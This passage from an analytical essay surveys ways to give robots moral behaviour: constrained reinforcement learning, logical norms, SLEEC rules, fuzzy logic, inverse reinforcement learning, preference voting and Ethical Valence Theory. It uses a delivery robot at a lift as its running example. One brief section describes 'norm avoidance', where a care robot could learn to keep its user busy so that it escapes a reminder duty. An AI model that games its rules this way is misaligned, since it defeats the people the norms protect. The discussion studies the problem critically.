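The cost has its own discount factor, γ_c. In the lift example, suppose displacing someone has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and there is no discounting. If the limit ξ is 0, the robot waits when the next lift is 3 minutes away, for a score of 7. It also waits when a breakdown makes the delay 20 minutes, even though waiting then scores −10 and asking would score 10. Unlike the fixed penalty of 4, this limit protects the wheelchair user however long the delay.

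The protection weakens as soon as ξ rises above 0. If ξ is 0.1, the best policy is to turn the person out on a random tenth of trips and wait on the others, which scores 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3. The robot meets its limit exactly, but that doesn't justify turning the person out on those trips. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about safety, that a policy can meet its budget on average and still take isolated unsafe actions. It proposes checking each action just before the robot takes it, against a threshold that depends on how much of the budget and the time remains.

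A defender of one reward function could reply, with some justification, that a limit on expected cost is just another way of setting a penalty. As Wachi and colleagues explain, expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected reward, so many algorithms solve the problem by searching for a suitable penalty. With ξ at 0.1 and a delay of 3 minutes, that penalty is 3, at which the robot is indifferent between asking and waiting. But a designer who sets the penalty directly has to foresee the delay. If the designer sets the limit instead, the algorithm finds the penalty, which rises to 20 when the delay rises to 20 minutes.

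Other versions limit something other than the average.

| What the designer limits | A version for the lift |
|---|---|
| Expected total | On average, at most 0.1 displacements a day |
| Chance of any violation | At most a 5 per cent chance that the robot displaces anyone during the day |
| Total in every possible run | Never more than one displacement a day |
| Every single step | No displacements |

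The limit on the expected number of violations and the limit on the chance of any violation can disagree about which robot is acceptable. Suppose one robot displaces ten people on 1 per cent of days, and another displaces one person on 10 per cent of days. Both average 0.1 displacements a day, so the limit on the expected number allows both. A 5 per cent limit on the chance allows the first robot and rules out the second, which is odd if a day with ten victims is worse than a day with one. The probability of any violation can never exceed the expected number of violations, so a designer can keep the chance to 5 per cent by limiting the expected number to 0.05, but that would also exclude the first robot. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on humanoid and aerial robots, likewise notes that a suitable limit on expected cost can imply a limit on probability without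 being equivalent to it.

A robot with a fixed allowance of damage must also remember how much it has used. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which going left earns reward but does one unit of damage, and going right ends the run. The best policy goes left until it has used up the permitted damage, then goes right. A robot that sees only its position cannot do this, because its position is the same each time it chooses. The paper therefore adds the remaining damage budget to the state. A delivery robot allowed one displacement a day would have to record whether it had already used it.

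### Turning ethical theories into constraints

Svegliato and colleagues build a more general system from three parts. The first is a model of the task, usually an MDP, which contains no ethics. An "ethical context" then holds the information needed to judge the robot's conduct, such as a list of forbidden states. Finally, a "moral principle" ρ takes a whole policy and classifies it as moral or immoral. The robot looks for the policy π with the highest value among those that pass:

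maximise V^π subject to ρ(π)

To solve this, they describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later occasions less weight. Both the expected reward and the simpler moral principles are linear in these frequencies, so linear programming, a standard method, finds the best policy. They also define the "price of morality" as the most value the robot loses in any state because of the constraint. At the lift, if the longest delay in the model is 8 minutes, the price of morality for a ban on displacement is 8.

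They turn three ethical theories into constraints of this kind, and acknowledge that the versions are simplified.

**Divine command theory** holds that an act is right or wrong because a divine being commands or forbids it. To apply this to a robot, the developer lists forbidden states, and the robot may take only actions that have no chance of leading to one. If displacing someone is forbidden, the robot at the lift may not ask the person to leave, even if people agree only 60 per cent of the time, or make a manoeuvre with a one-in-a-million chance of displacing someone. Almost any movement on a busy pavement carries some risk of a collision, so a robot that had to avoid every such risk could hardly move there.

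**Prima facie duties**, in the philosopher W. D. Ross's theory, are genuine duties that can conflict and override one another. The developer sets a penalty for neglecting each duty, and the expected total penalty must stay within a tolerance τ. This is a constrained MDP and has the same weakness. It also adds the penalties together, so a robot can neglect a serious duty if it is careful enough about minor ones.

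**Virtue ethics** judges an act by whether a virtuous person would do it in a similar situation. The developer supplies records of how moral exemplars acted, and in each state the robot may take only actions that an exemplar took in that state. For example, if the exemplar is a porter who always waited for the next lift, the robot must wait too. If no exemplar ever faced a jammed door, the robot has no permitted action when it faces one.

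The team tested the constraints on a simulated self-driving car making three journeys through a city. The car chose its route and drove at the speed limit or 10 mph above or below it. Each road had a 20 per cent chance of heavy pedestrian traffic. Rewards depended on travel time. The table gives the price of morality as a percentage of the value of the best unconstrained policy.

| Constraint | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
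|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command: no speeding | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Divine command: also no driving at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Prima facie duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Prima facie duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Virtue ethics: cautious exemplars | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Virtue ethics: exemplars who also avoid highways, the school and the college | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

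The second and fifth rows are identical because the developers had forbidden the car to do nearly the same things that their cautious exemplars avoided. Choosing divine command theory or virtue ethics therefore made no difference to how much the constraints reduced the car's performance on its objective. That loss depended on the list the developers had written, and the theories give little help with writing it.

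The team also compared constraints with rewards in a study of seven planning and robotics experts, who knew MDPs but not ethics. Each expert had to make the car meet the same requirements once by changing the reward function and once by setting duties, penalties and a tolerance. The car could never speed in heavy traffic, and in expectation it could speed in light traffic or drive at the limit in heavy traffic at most once. With duties, every expert produced a policy that met the requirements and was otherwise optimal. With rewards, most produced a car that broke the limit or drove more slowly than it had to. Development took an average of 24 minutes with duties and 45 with rewards.

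This is good evidence that a constraint is easier to write once the requirement is settled, although seven people is a small sample. The task also favoured constraints, because a tolerance can express "at most once in expectation" exactly. The fastest way to meet such a limit may be to speed at random on some trips. In an MDP, some policy that never randomises always earns the highest reward, so no change to the rewards could have made randomising the only best choice. A requirement such as "speed only if it saves at least ten minutes" might have suited the reward function better.

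### Norms as logical formulas

Some norms concern the order of events. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) imagine a home care robot that helps someone shower, makes breakfast and gives medication reminders. Breakfast is usually expected after the shower, and medication after breakfast except on fasting days, but another order may be quicker. The robot should also let the person linger over coffee. Makarova and Abbas keep the reward for the task and express such norms in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition.

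Their algorithm handles formulas of the form P≥λ(Φ U Ψ), which means that, with probability at least λ, Φ stays true until Ψ becomes true. For the lift, Φ could be "nobody has been displaced" and Ψ could be "the parcel has arrived", with λ set to 0.95. Makarova and Abbas admit that such thresholds can look arbitrary, but reply that engineers often derive them from the failure rates of components. Failure rates can justify a threshold for a motor, but they don't determine how often a robot may make someone leave a lift.

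The algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the norm. It then goes through the states one at a time, works out which actions keep the probability high enough, and switches to the best of them if that raises the expected reward. It stops when no permitted change in a single state would improve the policy. Makarova and Abbas give a proof that every policy along the way satisfies the norm and that the last one is a local optimum, though a much better policy may still exist. In a test with a robot on a six-state grid, the algorithm stopped at a policy worth 26.03, when the best policy that satisfied the norm was worth 78.71. Occasional random choices helped it get past local optima, but with another norm on the same grid, even the best setting found the top policy in only 42 of 100 runs.

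The guarantee about the norm also seems to have a gap. The norm concerns the whole run, but the published algorithm tests an action from the state where the robot takes it. Suppose the robot's first move has a 0.6 chance of reaching a junction and otherwise ends in failure. From the junction, one route is certain to satisfy the norm, and a more rewarding route satisfies it half the time. If the required probability, λ, is 0.5, the safe route passes because the whole run has a 0.6 chance of satisfying the norm. The algorithm would also accept the riskier route, because it meets the 0.5 threshold from the junction, but the chance for the whole run would then fall to 0.3. Checking again from the start after every switch would prevent this.

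### When, then, unless

Probabilistic logic is hard for a nurse or a lawyer to follow. Some researchers instead give robots plain-language constitutions or filter their actions by moral reasons. SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they can express, are a middle course. Each has the form "when something happens, then do this, unless some condition holds, in which case do that". *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users write these rules together. They start from a principle such as autonomy, choose something observable to stand for it, such as whether the user assents, and connect that to something the robot can do, such as recognise speech.

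Their example is a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Two of its rules, in ordinary English, are:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When the user is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the user does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

Suppose the user falls, says "don't call anyone", and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The first rule requires a call by minute 3, and the second forbids one until minute 4. To find such conflicts, researchers translate the rules into a formal language of timed events, and a program called a model checker searches for pairs of rules that no robot could always obey. Another tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, examines the whole set of rules at once and finds a worse fault, which is that the second rule stops the robot from calling for help when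 the user is unconscious and cannot assent.

Calinescu and colleagues repair the rule by shortening the ban to 1 minute and applying it only if the user is responsive. The robot therefore needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply. The repair removes both faults but also reduces how much the user's refusal counts. After the first minute, the rule lets the robot call for help even if the user is conscious and has said no, and a robot rewarded for the user's health might well do so. The designers could instead have kept the 4-minute ban and added "unless the smoke alarm sounds". The model checker would presumably accept either repair, so people still have to notice the moral difference between the two.

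De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, enforce SLEEC rules while a robot is running. A separate program monitors the robot's sensors, determines which rules apply and sends the robot the resulting obligations, which override its planned actions. The team wrote nine rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and meals in a rehabilitation centre. In 750 simulated cases with randomly chosen conditions, the program always selected the expected obligation, in 76 milliseconds on average. The team also demonstrated one rule on the humanoid robot ARI.

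These results show that software can apply the rules quickly and as written, but not that the rules are good. To check that, the team interviewed four academics who work on SLEEC, but no patients. One rule covers a patient who stops exercising. Normally, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they want. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. Each exception applies only if all the earlier ones do too. The robot therefore starts by encouraging a patient who stops early with a sore knee, and it shows the next exercise to one who finishes the set before reporting the sore knee.

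De Sanctis and colleagues defend the order as a way to avoid needless interruptions, and say that the robot's ordinary software should handle severe problems. Calinescu and colleagues instead interpret "unless" to mean that the last exception whose condition is true determines what the robot does, so the robot alerts the nurse in both cases. The experts who write a rule in plain words could easily approve it without realising that its effect depends on which software the robot runs.

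### When no policy satisfies every constraint

A robot carrying a parcel meets a wheelchair user in a narrow corridor. The only place to pull in is the doorway of a fire exit. If the robot must never make a wheelchair user reverse and must never block a fire exit, it has no permitted action.

Svegliato and colleagues call such a system "unrealizable" and advise the developer to reconsider its moral implications, and perhaps to change the model or the ethical context. Calinescu and colleagues go further and regard cancelling the project as a positive outcome if the people involved cannot agree on rules or build a robot that follows them. Constraints can therefore reveal that a robot should not be deployed, which a reward function cannot do because it always has some highest-scoring policy, but this advantage does not help once the robot is in use.

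Developers could write an exception for every conflict in advance, but *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes listing all the combinations as cumbersome and often intractable. The alternative is to rank the rules and let the robot break them as little as possible, starting with the most important. This ranking is lexicographic, meaning that a lower rule matters only when the robot's options do equally well on the higher ones. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) applies it to rules that each include a measure of how badly the robot has broken them, and assumes that a robot must sometimes break a rule for a greater cause. If sparing the wheelchair user ranks higher, the robot pulls into the doorway and leaves as soon as it can.

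*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) compares ranking to penalties and limits in a simple case, where an agent can reach its target faster by crossing an unsafe area. With a penalty, or with a limit above zero, the agent cuts through part of the area. With a limit of zero, or with safety ranked first, it goes around the area. If there were no way around, a limit of zero would have no solution, but ranking would still pick the route with the least danger.

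But a strict ranking gives the top rule too much weight. A robot that ranks the wheelchair user first would block the fire exit for an hour to spare them from reversing a metre. If the top rule is to minimise the probability of a collision, the lower rules may hardly ever affect the choice, because two actions seldom carry exactly the same risk. Rulebooks can leave some rules unranked, but several options may then remain, and someone still has to choose between them.

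A robot also needs instructions for what it ought to do after breaking a rule, which philosophers call a contrary-to-duty obligation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) gives the example of a robot that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it fails, ought to order more. Similarly, a robot that has turned someone out of a lift might have to call the next one for them. A test that only sorts policies into moral and immoral cannot express such obligations, because it treats a robot that makes amends the same as one that does not.

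### When the words are vague

Many rules depend on conditions such as distress, which a sensor cannot directly detect. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose handling such rules with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. In their example, a user asks a care robot to open the curtains. The robot should do so if the user is dressed. If the user is undressed, it should refuse, unless the user is highly distressed.

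To define "dressed", users give each kind of garment a value, and the robot adds up the values of what a person is wearing. If a top counts for 0.4, trousers count for 0.5 and the threshold is 0.8, someone wearing both counts as dressed because the total is 0.9.

To judge how distressed the user is, the robot uses age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. A typical rule is that if the person is old and the other three are high, distress is high. The weight of each rule is the degree to which its least satisfied condition is true. If "heart rate is high" is true to degree 0.45 and the other conditions are truer, the rule has a weight of 0.45. The robot then takes a weighted average in which low distress counts as 0.2, medium as 0.5 and high as 0.8. In the worked example, the average is 0.635. Assadi and Inverardi set the threshold at 0.6, so the robot treats the user as highly distressed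 and opens the curtains while the user is undressed.

The paper justifies the threshold on the grounds that "high" dominates above 0.6, but under its own formula the midpoint between medium and high is 0.65, so 0.635 is closer to medium. For example, weights of 0.55 for medium and 0.45 for high give exactly 0.635. With the threshold at 0.65, the same robot would keep the curtains closed.

Fuzzy logic makes the judgement explicit, so people can inspect the threshold and argue about it. It can also let users decide what counts as dressed. But it replaces the vague word with several precise numbers, each of which needs a justification. The measurements may also track something else. For example, someone may have a high heart rate because they have just used an exercise bike.

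### When nobody foresaw the case

Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable situation. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, agree that general, expressive and effective rules are extremely hard to produce. The constraint view is especially vulnerable to this problem because it leaves morality out of the objective, so in situations the rules don't cover, the robot only pursues its task.

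De Sanctis and colleagues define their robot's situation as ethically respectful when it triggers no rule, assuming that the rules are complete. They recognise that incomplete rules could let the robot behave unacceptably with no way to recover. But a situation that nobody foresaw triggers no rule, so their system cannot distinguish it from a harmless one.

A robot that learns may also find gaps that its designers did not intend. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses the term "norm avoidance" for cases where an agent escapes a norm by bringing about an exception to it. For example, a home care robot must tell its user when it is time to eat, or remind them later if they are busy. If reminding people slows down its other work, the robot could learn to keep the user busy by starting a conversation just before lunch. The proposed remedy is to record whether the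 agent caused the exception, and to hold it responsible if it did. This needs a model of cause and responsibility, which is much more than a list of rules.

Designers could instead forbid whatever the rules do not expressly allow, as the virtue-ethics constraint does. A robot in an unfamiliar situation would then have no permitted action and in practice would probably stop. Stopping is often safe, but a sudden stop led to Mark Chaney's collision with the delivery robot.

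## The case for learning the objective from people

A designer who writes a reward function or a set of rules has to predict what people will find acceptable. Some researchers doubt that anyone can do this, and would have the robot learn it from people instead. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that designers have very little chance of specifying an objective completely and correctly outside a laboratory or a board game. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he compares the designer to someone granted three wishes by a genie, who always uses the third to undo the first two.

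Quanta Magazine (2020) reports a more everyday failure. Self-driving cars in San Francisco have stalled in the street to avoid things like windblown plastic bags, because their programmers told them to avoid moving objects. Human drivers cope with the bag though few learned a rule about it, so their driving contains information that they would struggle to write down.

Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from human behaviour. The designer no longer has to write the objective, but still has to choose whom the robot learns from and how it interprets what they do.

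### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with behaviour and looking for a reward function that would explain it. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell imagines a household robot watching someone crawl out of bed, grind some brown things in a noisy machine, add steam and milk, and seem happy. The robot should conclude that the person values coffee in the morning. Russell and Andrew Ng set out the mathematical problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Abbeel and Ng applied the idea in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to tasks such as driving, where it is hard to say exactly how to trade off speed against caution.

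A typical algorithm guesses a reward function, works out the best policy for it, compares that policy with the demonstrations and adjusts the guess. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that this is true even when the learner has perfect information about the best behaviour. For example, a reward function that gives every action the same number fits any behaviour.

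Suppose a human porter, like the delivery robot, loses 1 for each minute of waiting and some unknown penalty for displacing a wheelchair user. One day the next lift is 3 minutes away and the porter waits, so the penalty is at least 3. Another day it is 12 minutes away and the porter asks the person to leave, so the penalty is at most 12. A robot with a penalty of 4 and a robot with a penalty of 11 would both have acted as the porter did on those two days. But when the next lift is 8 minutes away, the first robot asks the person to leave and the second waits. More observations would narrow the range, but some doubts would remain. If everyone leaves when the porter asks, watching can't reveal whether the porter minds displacing people or minds asking them.

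In the assistance game, Russell's preferred version, the robot has to maximise a reward function that the person knows and it does not. The person can deliberately teach the robot through their actions, for instance by waving it away from the lift. A robot that is unsure what people want also has some reason to let them switch it off, because their reaching for the switch is evidence that it has misjudged what they want.

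### Learning from shoplifters

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, object that a robot that learns from bad behaviour will behave badly. Their example, ShopWorld, is a simulated shop with one trinket on the shelf. The trinket costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the shopper, who has 50 dollars to spend. A shopper caught stealing loses 100. Leaving aside a penalty of 0.1 for each moment spent in the shop, and writing p for the chance of being caught, the options are worth:

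- Buy the trinket: 60 − 30 = 30
- Steal it: 60 − 100p
- Leave without it: 0

Theft has the higher expected reward when 60 − 100p is more than 30, which means when p is below 0.3. In a badly guarded shop, an ordinary reinforcement learner will learn by trial and error to steal. Arnold and colleagues conclude that a second learner that infers its reward from the first one's behaviour "will surely learn to shoplift as well".

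The simplest reply is to choose better demonstrators. Recognising an honest shopper is much easier than expressing honesty as a number, so this isn't circular, even though the designer must already know that stealing is wrong. But telling which shoppers are honest is harder than it looks. If the chance of being caught is 0.5, stealing is worth only 10, and even a shopper with no scruples buys the trinket. A robot trained on the customers of a well-guarded shop could learn to avoid being caught rather than to be honest, then steal as soon as the cameras broke. The informative demonstrators are people who pay when they could easily get away with stealing.

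In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) show how to learn from several imperfect people at once. For each demonstrator, someone sets a limit on how far that person's conduct could fall short of the best. The method then keeps only the reward functions consistent with every limit. Under certain conditions, it recovers rewards that make the best conduct optimal, even if none of the demonstrators behaved that way.

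A simplified version for ShopWorld shows how the declarations affect what the robot learns. With a 0.1 chance of being caught, stealing is worth 50 and buying 30, and the robot is trying to learn a moral penalty for theft. The penalty must be at least 20 if the designer declares a paying customer faultless, and at most 20 if the designer declares a thief faultless. If the designer instead allows that the thief may fall short by as much as 100, the thief's behaviour shows only that the penalty is at most 120. The method can therefore learn from bad examples, but someone must first specify how bad they are.

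Designers could have the robot model human error, so that it treats a theft as a lapse. But a theft looks the same whether it is an honest person's lapse or a dishonest person's success. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that a preference for simple explanations cannot settle the matter. The robot needs some prior assumption about how people go wrong, and for moral lapses that assumption already contains a view about what is right.

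In his talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), Russell says that a robot watching someone behave badly could understand the person's motives, and perhaps help the person resist them, instead of copying the behavior. The robot is also supposed to serve everybody's preferences, including the shopkeeper's. Suppose the trinket cost the shopkeeper 20. If the shopper buys it, the shopper gains 30 and the shopkeeper gains 10, for a total of 40. If the shopper steals it with no chance of being caught, the shopper gains 60 and the shopkeeper loses 20, so the total is still 40. Any chance of punishment lowers the total for stealing, so a robot that counts both people equally never does better by stealing than by buying.

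This is a much better result than copying the thief, but in an unwatched shop the robot is indifferent between theft and payment. To prefer paying, it would have to learn that the shopkeeper minds being robbed more than losing the same money some other way. It would also need a rule for combining the two people's preferences. Russell lists this among the open problems, along with what to do about the preferences of evil people.

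Russell also suggests learning from books, films and the web, which record what people do and how others react, including "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why". These records would contain plenty of disapproval of shoplifting. Arnold and colleagues would add explicit norms as constraints. They argue that this makes the robot easier to correct and helps with situations it has never observed and norms that depend on earlier events. But the robot would then need many of the same rules that defenders of constraints have trouble completing.

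### Learning from comparisons

People often judge conduct better than they practise it, so a robot can learn from their judgements instead. The usual method shows people two ways of behaving and asks which is better. It then looks for rewards that would make their answers likely, using a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

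Here R(A) and R(B) are the rewards for the two behaviours and e is about 2.718. Suppose the current model assigns a reward of 2 to waiting for the next lift and 1 to asking the person to leave. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that people will choose waiting 73 per cent of the time. If 80 out of 100 people choose it, training widens the difference to about 1.39, so that the formula predicts 80 per cent. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction as 2 and 1.

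The formula assigns a larger gap in reward when more people agree on a preference, which can mislead a robot that has to take risks. Suppose 99 per cent of people prefer a prompt delivery to a late one when nobody is in the way, and 80 per cent prefer a late delivery to displacing someone. The first gap is about 4.6 and the second 1.39. If displacing someone scores 0, a late delivery scores 1.39 and a prompt one 5.98. A robot that maximises expected reward would therefore accept a 76 per cent chance of displacing someone to avoid being late. But people may not think promptness matters much, even though nearly all of them prefer it.

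Designers can reduce this problem by asking people to compare risky manoeuvres directly. This requires including the risks in the questions, which not every project has done.

### Letting models of people vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues made the best-known attempt to apply preference learning to moral dilemmas in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). They argued that a machine can decide such dilemmas without a settled moral theory by combining people's opinions. They used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The car would use the system only for dilemmas that it could not avoid and that the law did not settle.

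The system first collects comparisons from each person, or "voter". It then learns a model of each voter, which is a list of weights on features such as the number of people at risk, their age group and whether they are crossing legally. Next, it averages everyone's weights into one summary model. Finally, when a dilemma arises, it applies a voting rule to the preferences that the summary model predicts.

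Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, for a summary model of this kind, the option with the highest average score is an acceptable winner under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never makes an option lose because it gained support. The car can therefore skip the election and choose the option with the highest average score, which makes the system, in effect, a single reward function whose weights come from a survey.

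However, averaging weights can lead to a different decision from counting votes. Suppose three voters each give a minute of delay a weight of −1. Two of them give displacing someone a weight of −2, and the third gives it −20. If the next lift is 5 minutes away, two of the three would have the robot ask the person to leave. But the average weight on displacement is −8, so a robot using the summary model waits. Whether that is a fault depends on whether strong feelings should count for more.

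On the Moral Machine data, the summary model and a vote among the individual models picked the same winner 98.2 per cent of the time with two options, and 95.1 per cent with ten. These figures measure agreement with the system's own models of voters rather than with the voters themselves. The voter models were probably rough, because the real voters had answered only about 14 comparisons each. In a simulation with 20 voters whose true preferences were known, the system found the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4 per cent with 100.

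Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of the noise in people's answers to cancel out in the average, and some of it should. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) found that people asked again about controversial scenarios changed their answers around 10 to 18 per cent of the time, and random changes of mind tend to balance out across a million voters. But averaging does not remove errors that most voters share, or correct a model with the wrong form. The system's linear weights make five deaths exactly five times as bad as one, whereas *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) cites experiments in which exponential functions often fitted people's judgements best.

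Noothigattu and colleagues admit that the questions also left out probabilities and degrees of harm. They understood the danger of treating how often people prefer an option as a measure of how much better it is, since they criticise a parallel project on kidney donation for doing so. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90 per cent of the time, it does not follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much.

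Later work kept the idea, which *Generative Social Choice* (2023) calls "virtual democracy", but changed most of the details. Some of the same researchers built a system for 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that distributes donated food. Its voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom answered up to 100 questions. The resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy, which is encouraging evidence for learning from a small group that knows the problem well. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) returned to the Moral Machine but judged that 13 comparisons were too few to model one person accurately, so it modelled each country instead and used those models as the voters.

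Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, found a more serious problem with the average. They consider a majority and a minority, each unanimous, and calculate how often the minority wins when the two groups disagree. By their formula, a minority of 20 per cent wins about 16 per cent of the disputes if the groups disagree about half of all cases, but about 6 per cent if they disagree about five cases in six. The minority therefore has the least influence when its views are most distinctive, which is worrying if the minority is people who use wheelchairs. People can also gain by misreporting their preferences, and whenever the two groups' strategies reach an equilibrium, the majority wins every dispute.

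One alternative is to pick a voter at random for each decision and follow that person's model. The minority then gets its proportional share of decisions and nobody gains by lying, but whether a robot made someone leave the lift would depend on chance.

Noothigattu and colleagues claim only that their system can make "credible" decisions. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that they never equate a credible decision with an ethical one. They hoped that designers would add ethical and legal principles over time and fall back on the vote when those principles did not settle a case. This gives the vote a more modest role than their title suggests.

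### The Ethical Decision Head

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people's judgements and a moral theory disagree. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, they trained software to take over a self-driving car when braking cannot prevent a collision and to choose between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. They wrote 200 scenarios, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. A codebook gave the "utilitarian" answer to each scenario, the action that hit the fewest pedestrians.

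The software learned from a composite reward:

R_total = 0.3 R_base + 0.7 R_learned + λ R_explicit

R_base covers basic safety. R_learned comes from a Bradley–Terry model of human comparisons. R_explicit can add a penalty taken directly from a moral theory, but it is turned off by default (λ = 0). Mbrice and colleagues say R_base encodes hard constraints, but with these weights a gain of 1 in R_learned outweighs any loss of less than about 2.3 in R_base.

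The comparisons came from two people at a college who had never formally studied the relevant moral theories. With their feedback, the software matched the codebook in 42.5 per cent of the test scenarios. When the team instead trained the software directly on a reward from the simulated environment, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is a final test result and the second is a peak, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain much of it.

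Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the software learned human ethics as people practise it. They say the raters rewarded inaction and self-sacrifice even when another action would have hurt fewer people, and the software accurately learned that preference. This is psychologically plausible, because people do often judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions. But the score cannot confirm it, because software that had learned the raters' ethics perfectly and software that had learned nothing useful could both disagree with the codebook more than half the time.

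The errors fit the conclusion badly. The software sometimes swerved right but never left, although left was the correct answer in 100 of the 200 scenarios. An aversion to intervening would discourage swerving in either direction, and it is hard to see why a preference for self-sacrifice would favour one side of the road. Self-sacrifice is also an odd explanation for disagreeing with this codebook. If the codebook counts only pedestrians, a car that endangers its own passengers to spare pedestrians should usually agree with it. Software that always swerved left would have beaten the trained system without learning any ethics, because it would have matched the codebook in half the scenarios.

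Mbrice and colleagues' own training curves suggest a more ordinary explanation, which is overfitting. At a certain point the learned reward levelled off while the true score, measured against the codebook, kept falling. They take this as confirmation that the reward model had learned accidental features of the raters' answers instead of a general pattern. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that the behaviour was not an artefact of model failure. With only two raters, a quirk of one person can look like a moral principle, and they accept that their findings concern this pair and not people in general. The paper does not report how often the two raters chose self-sacrifice, which would be a much more direct test than the software's behaviour.

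The experiment does show that a few people's comparisons can pull a system far from the theory its designers had in mind. Mbrice and colleagues ask whether human feedback is the right tool for making a system follow a particular theory. It probably isn't, since a designer who wants the fewest pedestrian casualties can simply reward that. But the codebook also came from a small team, who wrote the scenarios, graded them and revised the rules until the graders agreed. Even without the two raters, the car was still following a few people's moral judgement, now written as a rule.

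## The case for weighing separate moral claims

A self-driving car gives each action a single score, whether it learns from two raters or follows a codebook. Pluralists object to any such score because a total does not show how the harm is divided among people. Suppose one manoeuvre does 10 units of harm to one person, and another does 1 unit to each of ten people. The totals are equal, but the one person would have a much stronger complaint than any of the ten.

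Adding moral claims into one total also commits the robot to trade-offs that many people would reject. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, point out that if an injury scores −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are exactly as bad as a death. Lowering the score for a death to −10,000 only raises the number of injuries that equal it to a thousand. Pluralists accept that a robot has to pick one action eventually, but they want the claims to stay separate until then so that people can see whose claim lost and why.

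### Claims, valences and profiles

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) develop this idea for self-driving cars as Ethical Valence Theory in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*. Everyone in or near the car has a *claim* on how it behaves, and the claim is stronger the more badly the person would be hurt. Each person also has a *valence*, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to protect them over others. A *moral profile* is the rule that turns claims and valences into a choice.

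Evans and colleagues' sample ranking orders people by age and by whether they are on foot. Pedestrians aged 18 or under come first, followed by pedestrians over 65, young passengers, older passengers, other adult pedestrians and, last, other adult passengers. They drew it up to fit surveys in which people in Western countries preferred to spare the young and the vulnerable. A vehicle's rank depends on how many high-ranking people it carries.

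They describe two profiles:

- The **risk-averse altruist** protects the highest-ranked road user, as long as the risk to the car's own passengers is not severe.
- The **threshold egoist** protects the passengers, as long as the risk to anyone who ranks above them is not severe.

Both profiles allow the car some partiality towards its passengers, who may see it as acting on their behalf. Neither profile adds together harms to different people. Evans and colleagues take that restriction from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, in which an objection to a principle must be based on how the principle affects an individual. In Scanlon's theory, people test principles by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject them, but here the designers are supposed to do that beforehand, and the car applies the profile they chose.

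### When the car starts to deliberate

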